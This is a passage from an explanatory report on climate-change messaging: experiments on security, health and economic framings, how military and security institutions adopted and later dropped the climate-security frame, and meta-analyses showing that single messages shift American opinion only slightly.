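The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. The favourable experiments found changes in what people believed about the climate or the threat it poses, while the backfires in 2014 and 2015 lowered support for government action and the importance people gave to climate policy. The 2018 and 2019 experiments partly tested this explanation, since they asked the same people both kinds of question and only the answers about beliefs changed. But it can't account for the result from Payne and colleagues, who measured a belief and found that the military weakened it.

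Researchers have tested the messenger's role most directly, with conflicting results. In 2010, researchers found that a security article angered doubters, and they suspected that the lack of a suitable messenger was to blame. Bolsen and colleagues tested this idea and found some support for it. Republicans who read the security message from military leaders were somewhat less inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax, but those who read the environmental message from military leaders were somewhat more inclined to do so. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

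Sharing the audience's party may matter more than having a military background. *Who Said What*, a set of experiments on other subjects, found that frames moved people with strong political identities only when the speaker shared their ideology. In the 2018 climate experiment, Republican leaders increased Republicans' support for renewable energy laws more than military leaders did, and they did so with the environmental message. This result also passed only the looser threshold. Yet Zhou's Republican ex-congressman did no better than the Democrat. Perhaps readers saw a lone former politician as a maverick and a group of current leaders as representing the party, but that is a guess. In any case, campaigners can't do much with these findings unless Republican leaders are willing to deliver the message.

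Another guess is that "the military" means different things to different readers. A soldier with ten years' service, a group of generals and the Department of Defense share some of the same prestige, but in 2015 the department answered to President Obama, so Republicans may have taken its name as a sign that the message came from Democrats. None of these experiments tested this by attributing the same message to a soldier, a general and the department.

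The dates fit that idea. The two clearest backfires among Republicans come from Obama's presidency, and the two favourable military results come from Trump's first term, when a warning from the armed forces contradicted the president's views. But the experiments also differed in their texts, samples and questions, so the change of president is only one of many possible reasons for the different results. To test it, researchers would have to run the same experiment under presidents of different parties.

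Gainous and Merry tested whether the version of the security frame matters, and it clearly does. But the version can't fully explain why the findings differ, because the 2014 and 2018 messages produced different results even though both dealt largely with scarcity and conflict.

Chance is probably an important reason the results differ. With 53 people in a group, as in Zhou's experiment, a difference has to reach almost 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 in either direction, most experiments of that size will find no significant effect, and the rest will report one about four times too large or more, occasionally with the wrong sign. The 2018 experiment was much larger overall, but it had only about 57 Republicans for each version of the message. A real but small effect could easily have produced this mix of gains, losses and null results.

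Outside a survey, the security frame also has to compete with opposing messages. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) tested it in the same experiment that set the health frame against a message denying climate change. None of the four frames tested had much effect on people's belief in climate change, while the denial message weakened it, most of all among conservatives.

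## What happened when military and security institutions took up climate change?

The security frame worked better with security institutions than with conservative voters. After 2007 the Pentagon, the European Union, NATO and the UN Security Council all took up climate change as a danger to stability. They mostly prepared for a hotter world by protecting bases, planning for disasters and watching the Arctic, and did much less to slow the warming. In 2025 the US government stopped framing climate change as a security threat.

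### Eleven retired officers

President Clinton's Pentagon had already opened an office for environmental security in 1993. But the Bush administration later cut the programme's funding where it could and deleted the phrase "environmental security" from the national security strategy, according to *From 'securitization' of climate change to 'climatization' of the security field* (Oels, 2012).

Sherri Goodman, who had run that office, revived the idea at CNA. In September 2006 CNA convened 11 retired generals and admirals as a Military Advisory Board, chaired by Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff. Climate scientists, business leaders and intelligence officials briefed the board. In April 2007 it published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, which centred on Goodman's phrase "threat multiplier".

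CNA (2007) argues that warming cuts harvests and water supplies in countries where people already live close to the margin. Their governments can't cope, so people move, or extremists and armed groups gain ground. The United States then gets drawn in, to deliver aid or to fight. At a discussion of the report in May 2007, retired General Charles Wald gave the example of Darfur, where drought had pushed farmers onto land that herders used. The effect depends on tensions that already exist, so a drought that starts a war in one country might not start one in another.

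Sullivan also argued against waiting for more scientific certainty. He said that commanders who wait for complete information lose battles, and that the United States had spent billions during the Cold War to prevent a Soviet attack that was never likely.

The board made five recommendations:

1. Write the consequences of climate change into national security and defence strategies.
2. Take a stronger role in stabilizing the climate, including long-term targets for cutting emissions.
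3. Help poorer countries cope with the effects.
4. Make the armed forces more effective by using less fuel.
5. Assess how rising seas and extreme weather would affect US bases over 30 to 40 years.

The second recommendation mattered most for limiting warming, but the Pentagon had no power to carry it out. It could save its own fuel and inspect its own bases. So from the start, the institution endorsing the security framing controlled little of what the campaigners wanted.

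In *Climate of Subtle Conflict*, Mignone and Drapeau (2007) hoped the report might begin an era of cooperation between environmentalists and military planners, who rarely met.

### How the phrase spread

Congress responded quickly with a defence law, signed in January 2008, that required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its next strategies. The wording closely followed the board's first recommendation. In its 2010 review, the Pentagon described climate change as an "accelerant of instability" but added that it does not cause conflict alone. In its 2014 review, it used "threat multiplier". That year the CNA board went further and called climate change a "catalyst for conflict" (Mogelgaard 2014, *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*). The EU had adopted the "threat multiplier" language in 2008, and the UN secretary-general had done so in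 2009.

The security frame had its most surprising success in 2017, under a Republican president and Congress. A House committee added to the annual defence bill a passage calling climate change a direct threat to national security. When a Republican member tried to remove it, 46 Republicans joined the Democrats to keep it, and President Trump signed the bill. Few other statements about climate change could have attracted that many Republican votes. But the passage only required the Pentagon to report on the dangers to its bases and operations, so those members risked little by supporting it.

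### The Security Council

Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council on 17 April 2007, the same week that CNA published its report. Most speakers from developing countries objected that it was a development issue and belonged in the UN climate talks or the General Assembly, where they had a proper say. The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, conceded part of the point when she said that "bombs and bullets" could not solve the problem, according to the Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007).

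The Council later mentioned climate change in statements and in resolutions about particular places, such as the Lake Chad region in 2017. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution that would have asked the secretary-general to make climate risk a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records that 12 of the 15 members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The resolution failed because Russia's vote was a veto.

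The resolution had support from poor countries as well as rich ones. Niger had co-written the text, 113 countries had sponsored it, and International Crisis Group noted particularly high support in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. But the opponents raised serious objections. India's ambassador argued that rich countries were using the Council to evade their responsibilities in the climate talks, and asked them for $1 trillion in climate finance. China's ambassador pointed out that the most important response was to cut emissions, which the resolution did not address. Kenya voted in favour but declined to sponsor the text, and asked why some of its keenest supporters had been less forthcoming at the climate talks in Glasgow a month earlier.

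The veto blocked a general mandate but left most of the practical work in place. Instructions for peacekeeping missions largely kept their references to climate change through 2022, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). By June 2023 the Council had passed more than 70 resolutions and statements on climate-related security risks, but it still had no standing agenda item on the subject, as Day and Krampe noted in *Beyond the UN Security Council* (2023).

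### What is securitization?

China's ambassador also urged the Council to avoid the "securitization" of climate change. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, coined the term in the 1990s, and he and his colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School. In their theory, an issue becomes a security issue when a leader declares that it threatens the survival of a nation or another valued group, and the relevant audience accepts this. The leader then has permission to break the normal rules, perhaps by rushing a law through parliament or suspending people's rights. The issue counts as securitized even if the leader never uses that permission.

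Wæver and his colleagues mostly regarded this as a failure of ordinary politics. But a climate campaigner might find it attractive, because ordinary politics had achieved so little on climate change.

Oels concluded that, by this test, securitizing climate change had failed. Julia Trombetta had imagined that success might involve the Security Council imposing emissions targets, armies attacking polluting factories, or governments monitoring each person's emissions. None of this happened. Governments passed drastic laws within weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and during the 2008 financial crisis, but they referred climate change to the UN negotiations, which continued at their usual pace.

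In March 2025, days before Germany's newly elected parliament met, the outgoing one changed the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the national borrowing limit. It acted out of alarm about Russia and doubts about American protection. The same deal included €100 billion for climate policy, but that was because the Greens bargained for it in return for the votes needed to reach a two-thirds majority.

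### Deudney's warning

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, had made a different objection in 1991, when environmentalists were first adopting the language of national security. In an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that pollution and war have too little in common to be described in the same terms. Enemies attack on purpose, while pollution is a side effect of farming, driving and heating houses. Most environmental problems cross national borders. Many things that kill people, such as disease and old age, are not security threats in any useful sense.

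His fourth point was that armies are badly suited to environmental protection. They are secretive and hierarchical, and they train people to kill and destroy. Protecting the environment means changing how almost everybody builds, farms and disposes of waste. If governments give armies that job, armies will rely on the methods they already use.

Deudney also doubted that the urgency would last, because people tire of emergencies and hurried solutions are often bad. He worried about "us against them" thinking, too. Americans who learned to see environmental damage as a foreign threat might care more about deforestation in Brazil than about their own.

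The Copenhagen School feared that governments would take extraordinary measures in the name of climate security, but Deudney's argument about organizations would hold even if the measures were routine. Oels prefers a third theory, from the Paris School, which studies the daily work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts. On this view, climate change was "climatizing" the security field. Officials were adding it to their existing scenarios and early-warning systems, and borrowing some methods from climate science. This account fits the record better than a state of emergency does.

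### Whose security?

Much also depends on whose security people mean. *Climate change and security* (McDonald, 2018) shows that the phrase "climate security" covers quite different ideas of what the threat is, who faces it and what to do about it.

If a crowded river delta floods more often each decade, a government concerned with *national security* asks whether the floods will unsettle a neighbour, damage a naval base or send migrants to its border, and it may strengthen the base and the border. A government concerned with *human security* would try to protect the people who live in the delta, through flood shelters, hardier crops and less poverty. *Ecological security*, which McDonald favours, concerns the resilience of ecosystems and the needs of the most vulnerable, including poor people abroad, future generations and other species. It gives the strongest reason to cut emissions, because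 nothing else protects all of them.

The CNA board and most American officials used the first meaning, while UN reports tended to use the second. Almost no government has organized its policy around the third, and it is unclear which ministry would. This was a problem for campaigners because the word "security" covers all three meanings, so a general and an environmentalist could agree that climate change was a security threat and still want different things done.

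### Piers, runways and fuel

The armed forces had practical reasons to care about climate change. The US Navy began raising piers in the 1990s. In January 2019, the Pentagon reported to Congress that 53 of the 79 important bases it had examined already had recurrent flooding. A few months earlier, Hurricane Michael had wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which cost nearly $5 billion to rebuild.

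The Biden administration was treating climate change as a leading threat, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2023 included about $3.1 billion for climate measures, or 0.4% of the total. About $2 billion of that was for making bases more resilient. In *Climate Change and Global Security* (2024), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended better climate modelling and a review of where bases are and how to protect them. A decade earlier, the Center for Climate and Security (2014) quoted Sharon Burke, a former Pentagon official in charge of energy, as saying that the Pentagon's main contribution was keeping the forces ready and that cutting emissions came second.

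Military and climate goals overlapped most on saving fuel. An Army study estimated that one soldier or contractor was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. At that rate, a unit that needed 48 convoys a year and halved its fuel use would avoid one casualty a year on average and halve its emissions from fuel. But the military wanted to save fuel in order to fight better, and a commander could just as well use the saved fuel for longer patrols.

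The Arctic most clearly shows the military habit of treating climate change as a contest between rival states. In 1956 the oceanographer Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming, told Congress that melting ice could open Russia's northern coast and make Russia a great maritime power. In 2021 US intelligence agencies were still forecasting "strategic competition" in a melting Arctic. *The US military's fatal stance on climate change* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that this focus gets the priorities backwards, because more patrols burn more fuel and do nothing to stop the ice melting.

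Even this limited work was patchy. For *A "precariously unprepared" Pentagon?*, Burnett and Mach (2021) asked researchers and practitioners from the US military community how far knowledge about climate risks shaped decisions. Arnall's (2023) review of the field, *Climate change and security research*, cites their work as evidence that the Pentagon's many climate reports led only to "selective integration" into existing plans.

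### Borders and migration

Oels reports that environmental groups had promoted the idea of "climate refugees" since the late 1980s, partly to embarrass governments that refused to act. Security planners then took up the idea. The CNA board expected the United States and Europe to face "mounting pressure" to accept migrants from Latin America and Africa. The EU's 2008 report on climate and security warned of additional "migratory stress". In 2021 the US Department of Homeland Security predicted that disasters would have "sweeping implications" for border security.

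The evidence for this part of the argument is weak. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review of the research, finds that recent studies increasingly support a link between climate and conflict under certain conditions, such as where poverty coincides with the exclusion of an ethnic group. It finds rather limited support for the idea that migration connects the two. Arnall describes a study of refugee flows across 157 countries between 2006 and 2015. It found no robust link between climate shocks, conflict and asylum seeking over the whole period, but it did find one from 2010 to 2012, around the time of the Arab Spring.

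The Transnational Institute, a research group critical of the military, calculated that seven rich countries with high emissions spent more than twice as much on border and immigration enforcement between 2013 and 2018 as on climate finance for poorer countries. The comparison shows a good deal about these governments' priorities, but it is weak evidence that the security frame hardened borders. Governments were already tightening borders for reasons that had little to do with climate, and would very probably have spent most of that money even if military institutions had never taken up the issue. Arnall reports a more modest and more convincing finding by Trombetta, that the EU incorporated the prospect of climate migration into its existing system for controlling migration.

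Campaigners gained little from military and security institutions taking up climate change. Messages about migration had done badly with the public in all five countries where researchers compared them with other climate messages.

### Did emissions fall?

Military emissions are large but easy to exaggerate. The Pentagon emitted about 51 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2021, more than many countries but under 1% of the American total. Its emissions had fallen since the height of the Iraq war, largely because it was fighting less.

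Governments also kept their armed forces out of most climate rules. The US Defense Department successfully pushed to leave most military emissions out of reporting under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, according to the Bulletin essay. President Biden's administration exempted the military from its programme of deep emissions cuts, even as his defence secretary called climate change an "existential threat".

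The Pentagon produces about 1% of American emissions, so the main test of the security frame was whether it helped to pass laws for the rest of the economy. It won over a few influential people, including John Warner, a Republican senator and former Navy secretary, who cited national security when he co-sponsored a cap-and-trade bill called the Climate Security Act. In June 2008 the bill got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. The House's 2009 climate bill, which also had "security" in its title, died in the Senate.

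Europe offers a more successful example. Trombetta argues that worries about energy supplies and the climate together helped the EU agree on a common energy policy, including a target of 20% renewable energy. Russia's gas dispute with Ukraine in 2006 had heightened the worry about supplies. But European governments already wanted climate policy, so the security argument gave them another reason for it, which is easier than what American campaigners had wanted the argument to do.

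### Is the charge of militarization overstated?

Critics had warned that treating climate change as a security issue would lead to extreme measures, but Arnall finds that governments have done little of the kind. People who describe climate change as an existential threat tend to propose mundane responses. Audiences also resist the security framing. India's government dismissed alarming talk of climate security as a Western negotiating tactic, and in Mexico the war with drug cartels left little attention for it.

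He is probably right about extreme measures. But much of his evidence counts equally against the frame's supporters, who hoped that the word "security" would bring money and urgency. Some of it is also compatible with Deudney's warning. Europe used its ordinary border controls, which shows there was no state of exception, but those controls may still harm the migrants they turn back.

Hardt, Jayaram and colleagues are more critical in *The challenges of the increasing institutionalization of climate security*, but they still oppose rejecting all military involvement out of hand. They describe armed forces that focus mainly on how climate change affects their own bases and energy supplies, and rich countries that see the danger as lying mostly in poorer ones. They agree with Arnall at least about the armed forces, since both rely on the finding about selective integration.

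### The Pentagon drops the subject

In *How Prioritizing Climate Change Could Weaken America's Military*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected to Biden-era orders that defence officials build climate change into their most important plans, arguing that analysis of the threat was still too elementary. The simpler, popular version of opponents' counter-frame was that the armed forces should concentrate on fighting.

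Trump's first term did limited damage to the military's climate work. He revoked Obama's climate instructions in 2017 and the Pentagon largely stopped mentioning climate change in public, but internal work continued, according to The Daily Beast's *The Surprising Ally in Fighting Global Warming*.

This changed in Trump's second term. On 20 January 2025 he rescinded Biden's order putting climate change at the centre of foreign policy and national security. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, including work on climate change and migration, and expected to save about $30 million in the first year. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the department did not do "climate change crap". Later that month the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out climate change for the first time in more than a decade. The administration's National Security Strategy,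 published late in the year, rejected "climate change" and "Net Zero" as disastrous ideologies.

Some of the work continues under other names. The Bulletin essay reports that, as of August 2026, the Pentagon had abandoned its plans for cutting emissions but was still making vehicles more efficient, adding renewable energy at bases and protecting them against disasters. Federal law helps because it requires bases to plan for "extreme weather events" and for changes in "environmental conditions", a definition that never mentions the climate. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* reports that Pentagon leaders have abandoned adaptation plans as well. The two accounts may be describing different programmes. Heat has sidelined or injured more than 10,000 troops since 2018, so commanders can't ignore it whatever the policy is.

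Teaching may have changed too. In *West Point ordered professors not to teach human causes of climate change*, Sampson (2026) reported that a professor sued West Point, the Army's officer academy, in August 2026. The professor alleges that the academy barred its faculty from teaching about humans' role in warming and later dismissed him.

### Germany keeps the frame

Three weeks after Trump's order, Germany published a national assessment of climate risks to its security. Its foreign intelligence service helped write the assessment, along with a think tank, a military university and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The United States, a close ally, was cancelling research on the subject at the time.

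Keeping the security frame did not make the German army green, though. Military spending there rose by 118% between 2016 and 2025. Stuart Parkinson, who tracked the emissions plans of 20 NATO members, found that the German and British forces had made large cuts, but a good portion came from cleaner national electricity grids, which were a result of civilian energy policy. That policy had wide political support, which is probably also why the security frame survived in both countries, because neither government had been relying on its generals to make the case for climate action.

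### What was the endorsement worth?

American campaigners had valued the Pentagon as an independent witness. But the armed forces answer to the president. That obedience gave official Pentagon statements their authority, and it also let the next president withdraw them. Unlike serving officers, the retired officers of 2007 could go on saying what they liked.

The legal basis of a climate commitment also affected how quickly Trump could undo it. The EPA's endangerment finding rested on a statute and a long scientific record, so his officials needed more than a year to repeal it and then had to defend the repeal in court. Much of the Pentagon's climate policy consisted of orders, strategies and research budgets, and Trump cancelled the most important order on his first afternoon back in office.

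More endorsers would have helped only if they didn't all answer to the same person. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security all warned about climate change in 2021. They looked like three separate authorities, but all three answered to Biden then and to Trump four years later.

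## How far can any reframing move public opinion?

A single message about climate change usually moves American opinion by a few percentage points at most, and tends to change beliefs more than support for policy. Arguing from health, jobs or security instead of climate risk adds little that researchers can reliably detect. A rival message cancels much of the gain, and few experiments have tested how long these effects last.

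Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read or watched a message once. Campaigners hoped to repeat their frames for years through people the audience trusted, and the effect of doing that is much harder to test.

### New reasons for the same policy

*Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with a total of 1,675 Americans. Some participants read the usual justification for climate policy, that it reduces the risks of warming. Others read that it would bring innovation and jobs, build stronger communities or improve health. The experiments then measured support for government policy and willingness to change one's own behaviour and to act as a citizen.

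None of the new justifications reliably beat the usual one on any of the three measures, either overall or among sceptics. In the first experiment, some of the larger differences among people who did not think warming was serious favoured the usual justification, though chance could explain them.

Bernauer and McGrath think participants had already heard so much about climate change that one more paragraph could hardly affect them. They advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because money and public attention are limited and governments and scientists have already invested heavily in that argument.

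The results support that advice only in part. If all the justifications do equally well, a campaigner loses no support by talking about jobs. The better reason to stay with climate risk is that the other arguments can lead to policies, such as requiring soot filters, that do less to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The experiments compared the new frames with a climate message rather than with no message, so they don't show that the messages had no effect. Because the sample was split among several messages, small differences could also easily have gone unnoticed.

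British evidence on jobs is no more encouraging. A 2011 study by Matthew Lockwood tested arguments about energy security and economic opportunity against one about climate. The security argument raised support for expanding renewable energy, while the economic argument lowered it. Many Britons apparently suspected the new jobs would go abroad. Neither argument changed support for energy-efficiency rules or aid to developing countries.

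### Adding a denial message

Lockwood's participants heard no opposing argument, but McCright, Charters and colleagues included one in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (2016). In early 2014 they gave 1,591 Americans one invented news article each, from a set of ten. The basic article mentioned a UN climate report and calls to cut emissions. Other versions added about 300 words arguing that cutting emissions would help the economy, national security or public health, or would fulfil a Christian duty to look after God's creation. Half of the articles ended with 142 words of climate denial.

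The economic and security arguments did convince people of their immediate point. On a seven-point scale, people who read the economic version rated the effect of emissions cuts on the economy 1.16 points higher than people who read only the basic article. The security version raised the equivalent rating for national security by 1.00. With the denial message added, these gains were still 0.83 and 0.66. The health version raised its equivalent rating by only 0.36, and that gain did not survive the denial message.

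But only the economic version made people more supportive of cutting emissions. Readers of the security article accepted that climate policy would make the country safer, but they didn't become more supportive of the policy. A frame can therefore convince people of the benefit it describes without increasing their support for the policy.

The denial message was less than half as long as the arguments for action, but it reduced belief in climate change, trust in the science, awareness of the consequences and support for cutting emissions. The researchers estimated that support for emissions cuts fell by about 0.6 points among the most conservative readers and 0.3 points among moderates, and did not fall among the most liberal.

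McCright and colleagues suggest that the denial message worked because people already knew it well, whereas Bernauer and McGrath use familiarity to explain why their own messages did not work. Both could be right if conservatives are reminded which side they are on when they hear familiar denial, but learn nothing new from a familiar argument for climate policy. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

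### What do the experiments add up to?

A meta-analysis pools many experiments by averaging their standardized effects, usually giving larger studies more weight. Two have covered climate messages, and their results on policy differ.

Li and Su (2018), in *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication*, pooled 27 comparisons from nine published studies (ten, according to the abstract). The average effect was 0.17. Economic frames had the largest effect, at 0.29, followed closely by environmental frames at 0.28. Health frames had almost no effect, at 0.04.

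The ranking is much less informative than it looks. The health result comes from one comparison, in a study of volunteers who collect data for scientists. The economic result comes from four comparisons, three of which had fewer than 75 people each. Li and Su counted security messages under "geographical identity", along with messages about local damage and a region's share of emissions, so they give no separate estimate for security. Chan and colleagues' much larger review is a far better guide to the health frame.

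*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) covered a much larger body of evidence, with 76 experiments and 76,033 participants. It included every kind of message that researchers had compared with a control group, from statements about scientific agreement to appeals to religion. Messages meant to increase belief or concern had an average effect of 0.08, about half of Li and Su's figure.

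The table shows the average effect on each outcome. The last column converts each effect into percentage points for a public that starts evenly split, using the same rule of thumb as before.

| Type of message and outcome | Average effect | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive message: belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 | 5 points |
| Supportive message: belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 4 points |
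| Supportive message: concern or worry | 0.08 | 3 points |
| Supportive message: support for climate policy | 0.01 | under half a point |
| Supportive message with opposing arguments: all outcomes | 0.01 | under half a point |
| Sceptical message alone: all outcomes | −0.29 | −11 points |

The policy result is the most discouraging, because the reframings were meant to change policy. People can accept that the world is warming without wanting a new tax. Rode and colleagues add that some of the messages were never meant to change views on policy, and that people may need to hear how a policy works as well as why it matters.

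Li and Su estimated the effect on policy support at 0.33, based on nine comparisons and with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.61. Rode and colleagues used 70 estimates from 34 groups of participants, so their analysis deserves far more weight. They found no reliable differences between types of message, but their results can't be used to rank the three frames because they had only four samples for economic messages, three for security messages and no separate category for health.

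Sceptical messages had more than three times the effect of supportive ones. Rode and colleagues suggest that people may welcome a reason to think a frightening problem is less serious. Only 14 studies tested sceptical messages, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the direction matches the result of McCright and colleagues' experiment.

### Why do so many studies report success?

If the true effects are this small, most experiments should fail to find them. A comparison with 500 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.08 only about a quarter of the time. Yet *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, 2024) found that 111 of 121 published studies, or 92%, reported a significant main effect.

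Part of the explanation is innocent, because the reviewers counted a study as successful if any one of its messages had a significant effect, which gave researchers who tested several messages several chances to succeed. But if each try had a one-in-four chance, a researcher would need about nine independent tries to succeed 92% of the time.

Publication bias probably explains some of the rest. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers who expect a rejection may not submit non-significant ones. Fesenfeld and colleagues contacted the 173 people who had written the 121 studies, and 63 replied. Fifty said they had also found non-significant effects. Of those, 38 had tried to publish them and 24 had succeeded, mostly by including them in the same paper as a significant result. None of the 121 studies had a preregistered plan, which publicly lists the intended tests in advance and so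 makes it harder to pick the best results afterwards.

Two of the reviewers, Bernauer and Beiser-McGrath (named as McGrath in the 2016 experiments), were not neutral, because they had already argued that reframing seldom works. But the replies came from researchers whose published experiments had mostly succeeded.

Rode and colleagues tested for publication bias in a different way and found little sign of it. They checked whether small studies showed unusually large effects. Results vary more in small studies, so if journals reject the disappointing ones, the small studies that get published will tend to overstate the effect. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rode and colleagues asked researchers for their data and used every relevant comparison, including failed ones published alongside a success. Their average of 0.08 may therefore be fairly close to the true effect,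 while someone who reads only the headline results of published papers will expect far too much.

### Do Republicans need a different message?

Many experiments seem to support the campaigners' belief that conservatives need different arguments. Fesenfeld and colleagues found 97 studies that reported results for subgroups, and in 85 of them there was at least one significant difference between subgroups.

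Such differences can be misleading even in a well-run experiment. Suppose a message moves people over 60 by 10 points, whatever their party, and moves nobody else. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats in the sample are over 60, the message will move Republicans by 6 points and Democrats by 4. A researcher may conclude that the message appeals to Republican values, when the difference comes entirely from age. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because researchers can't randomly assign people to parties.

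Fesenfeld and colleagues reanalysed ten American studies that had reported party differences. They used a statistical method that considers age, education, income and gender alongside party and discards weak effects. In nine of the ten, they could no longer distinguish the party differences from zero. In one study, which compared calling a charge a "tax" with calling it an "offset", age seemed to account for the apparent difference between Republicans and Democrats.

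One of the nine was Singh and Swanson's experiment, in which Republicans who read a message with an official source rated climate policy lower. Its being one of the nine weakens one of the two clearest cases of a backfire among Republicans. The other is Zhou's result, a drop of about half a standard deviation. A drop that large would be very unusual, since Rode and colleagues estimate that 95% of average effects among conservatives should fall between −0.05 and 0.19.

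The ten studies in the reanalysis all had public data, so they may not be typical, and a method that discards weak effects can also discard small, real ones. But Rode and colleagues also found very similar averages for liberals (0.09), moderates (0.09) and conservatives (0.07).

This gives campaigners less reason to fear that an ordinary climate message will repel Republicans, and less reason to write a special one for them. It also means messages won't close the gap between the parties. If a message moved both parties 3 points in the same direction, the 56-point gap in Pew's March 2026 poll would remain.

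### Ten famous messages in one experiment

Messages are hard to compare across separate studies because each study has its own sample and questions. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many messages at once against the same control group. Voelkel and colleagues published a megastudy of popular climate messages in January 2026. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle in August 2023, before seeing the results.

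*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes a tournament of climate messaging strategies. The researchers searched 157 papers and chose the ten most-cited strategies. In five preliminary studies with 3,216 people, they tried to replicate three of the best-known strategies and found limited evidence that they worked. They then let the original researchers revise their messages before the main experiment.

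That experiment had 13,544 participants, matched to the US population. The researchers measured their belief in climate change, concern, support for policy and intentions to act politically before and after showing them a message. They also gave participants a chance to donate real money to environmental groups. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.10 more than 99% of the time.

Of the ten messages, six raised belief in climate change, seven raised concern, six raised support for climate policy and eight raised political intentions. The gains were mostly between 1 and 4 percentage points. A message about scientific agreement, which also warned readers about fake debates, raised belief the most, by 3.1 points, or about 14% of the gap between the parties. One message lowered concern by 0.8 points.

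The gain in policy support was small, though larger than Rode and colleagues' average of nearly zero. The revised messages may have been better than the older ones, and measuring people's views twice makes small changes easier to detect.

No message increased donations. The scientific-agreement message reduced them by about 4 points, even though it was the best at changing beliefs. In general, the messages that changed attitudes most were no better at raising money. A campaign that chose its message from a survey of attitudes could end up with less money than if it had sent no message.

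Twelve of the 90 tests for differences between parties were significant, where chance alone would produce four or five. People's earlier level of concern mattered more often, in 26 of 90 tests, and those who were already concerned tended to move further, the opposite of what campaigners had hoped.

These results don't directly prove much about health, jobs and security framings, because the messages that most increased belief, concern and political intentions were about other things. The message that raised concern most, by 2.5 points, was about keeping American land pure. Like the health frame, it makes people think about pollution, but it appeals to disgust rather than worry about illness. The message that raised political intentions most, by 3.7 points, presented environmental protection as a way to preserve the American way of life. This patriotic appeal is the closest to the security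 frame, though it doesn't mention the military or failing states. None of the three messages made an argument about jobs.

So the megastudy is good evidence of how far a short climate message can move Americans, but weak evidence of which of the campaigners' three frames works best. A health or jobs message could do several times better than the strongest of ten messages that researchers had spent years developing, but that would be surprising.

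Interventions can sometimes prompt action. A second megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), tested 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents to see which would lead to public, political or financial support for climate action. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports better results for some of them, including gains in financial action among Republicans. But many of these were exercises, such as writing about patriotic reasons to protect the environment. Writing a paragraph takes more thought than glancing at an advertisement, and few campaigns can get voters to do it.

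### What happens when opponents reply?

Framing seems to have a larger effect in politics generally than on climate. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) pooled framing experiments on many political subjects and found an average effect size of 0.41 on attitudes. This was 0.18 when people also saw a rival frame, and the effect on behaviour was 0.11.

The first figure overstates what one side can gain by speaking. Rode and colleagues quote a lower estimate from the same work, 0.24, for positive frames compared with a control group. That is still three times the climate average. Many people have settled views on climate change after hearing about it for decades, so an unfamiliar subject leaves more room for persuasion.

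A rival frame removed a little over half of the effect, which fell from 0.41 to 0.18. Climate campaigners may lose more of the effect, since opposing arguments removed all of it in Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment on renewable energy.

Most framing experiments measure people's opinions immediately after the message. Fesenfeld and colleagues found few that surveyed the same people again later, so nobody knows how quickly most climate framing effects fade. Evidence from election campaigns suggests that they can fade quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize where and when it broadcast about $2 million of advertisements. The television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences in the week they ran, but most of the effect was gone within another week or two.

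Voelkel made a similar point about climate messages. "These short-term messages are not medical surgeries," he told Reinhart and Pobis. He compared them to a session of physical therapy, and a patient who stops after one session should not expect much.

### Three points in an electorate

Suppose 2 million people in a state will vote on a clean-electricity law. Without a campaign, 49% would vote for it and 51% against, so it would lose by 40,000 votes.

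If every voter saw a message that raised support by 3 points, the law would get 52% and win by 80,000 votes. Sixty thousand people would have switched from "no" to "yes", each changing the margin by two votes. It is generous to assume that a 3-point effect would switch that many votes, because an average on an attitude scale can rise by 3 points when people become surer of what they already thought, without anyone changing sides.

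Opponents then answer that the law will raise bills. If their answer weakens the first message as much as rival frames did in Amsalem and Zoizner's analysis, the gain shrinks to 3 × (0.18 / 0.41), or about 1.3 points. The law gets 50.3% of the vote and wins by 12,000 votes.

But no campaign reaches everyone. If only half of the voters see the exchange, the gain is about 0.65 points, and the law loses by 14,000 votes. It also loses if everyone sees both messages but the gain is under half a point, as it was in the climate experiments that combined supportive and opposing arguments.

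Framing can therefore decide a very close vote on a climate law, but it would not win a majority for a law that started with 40% support. It would usually matter less in an election between candidates, since hardly anyone chooses a candidate mainly because of climate change, and a voter can come to like a climate policy without switching parties.

### What single messages can't test

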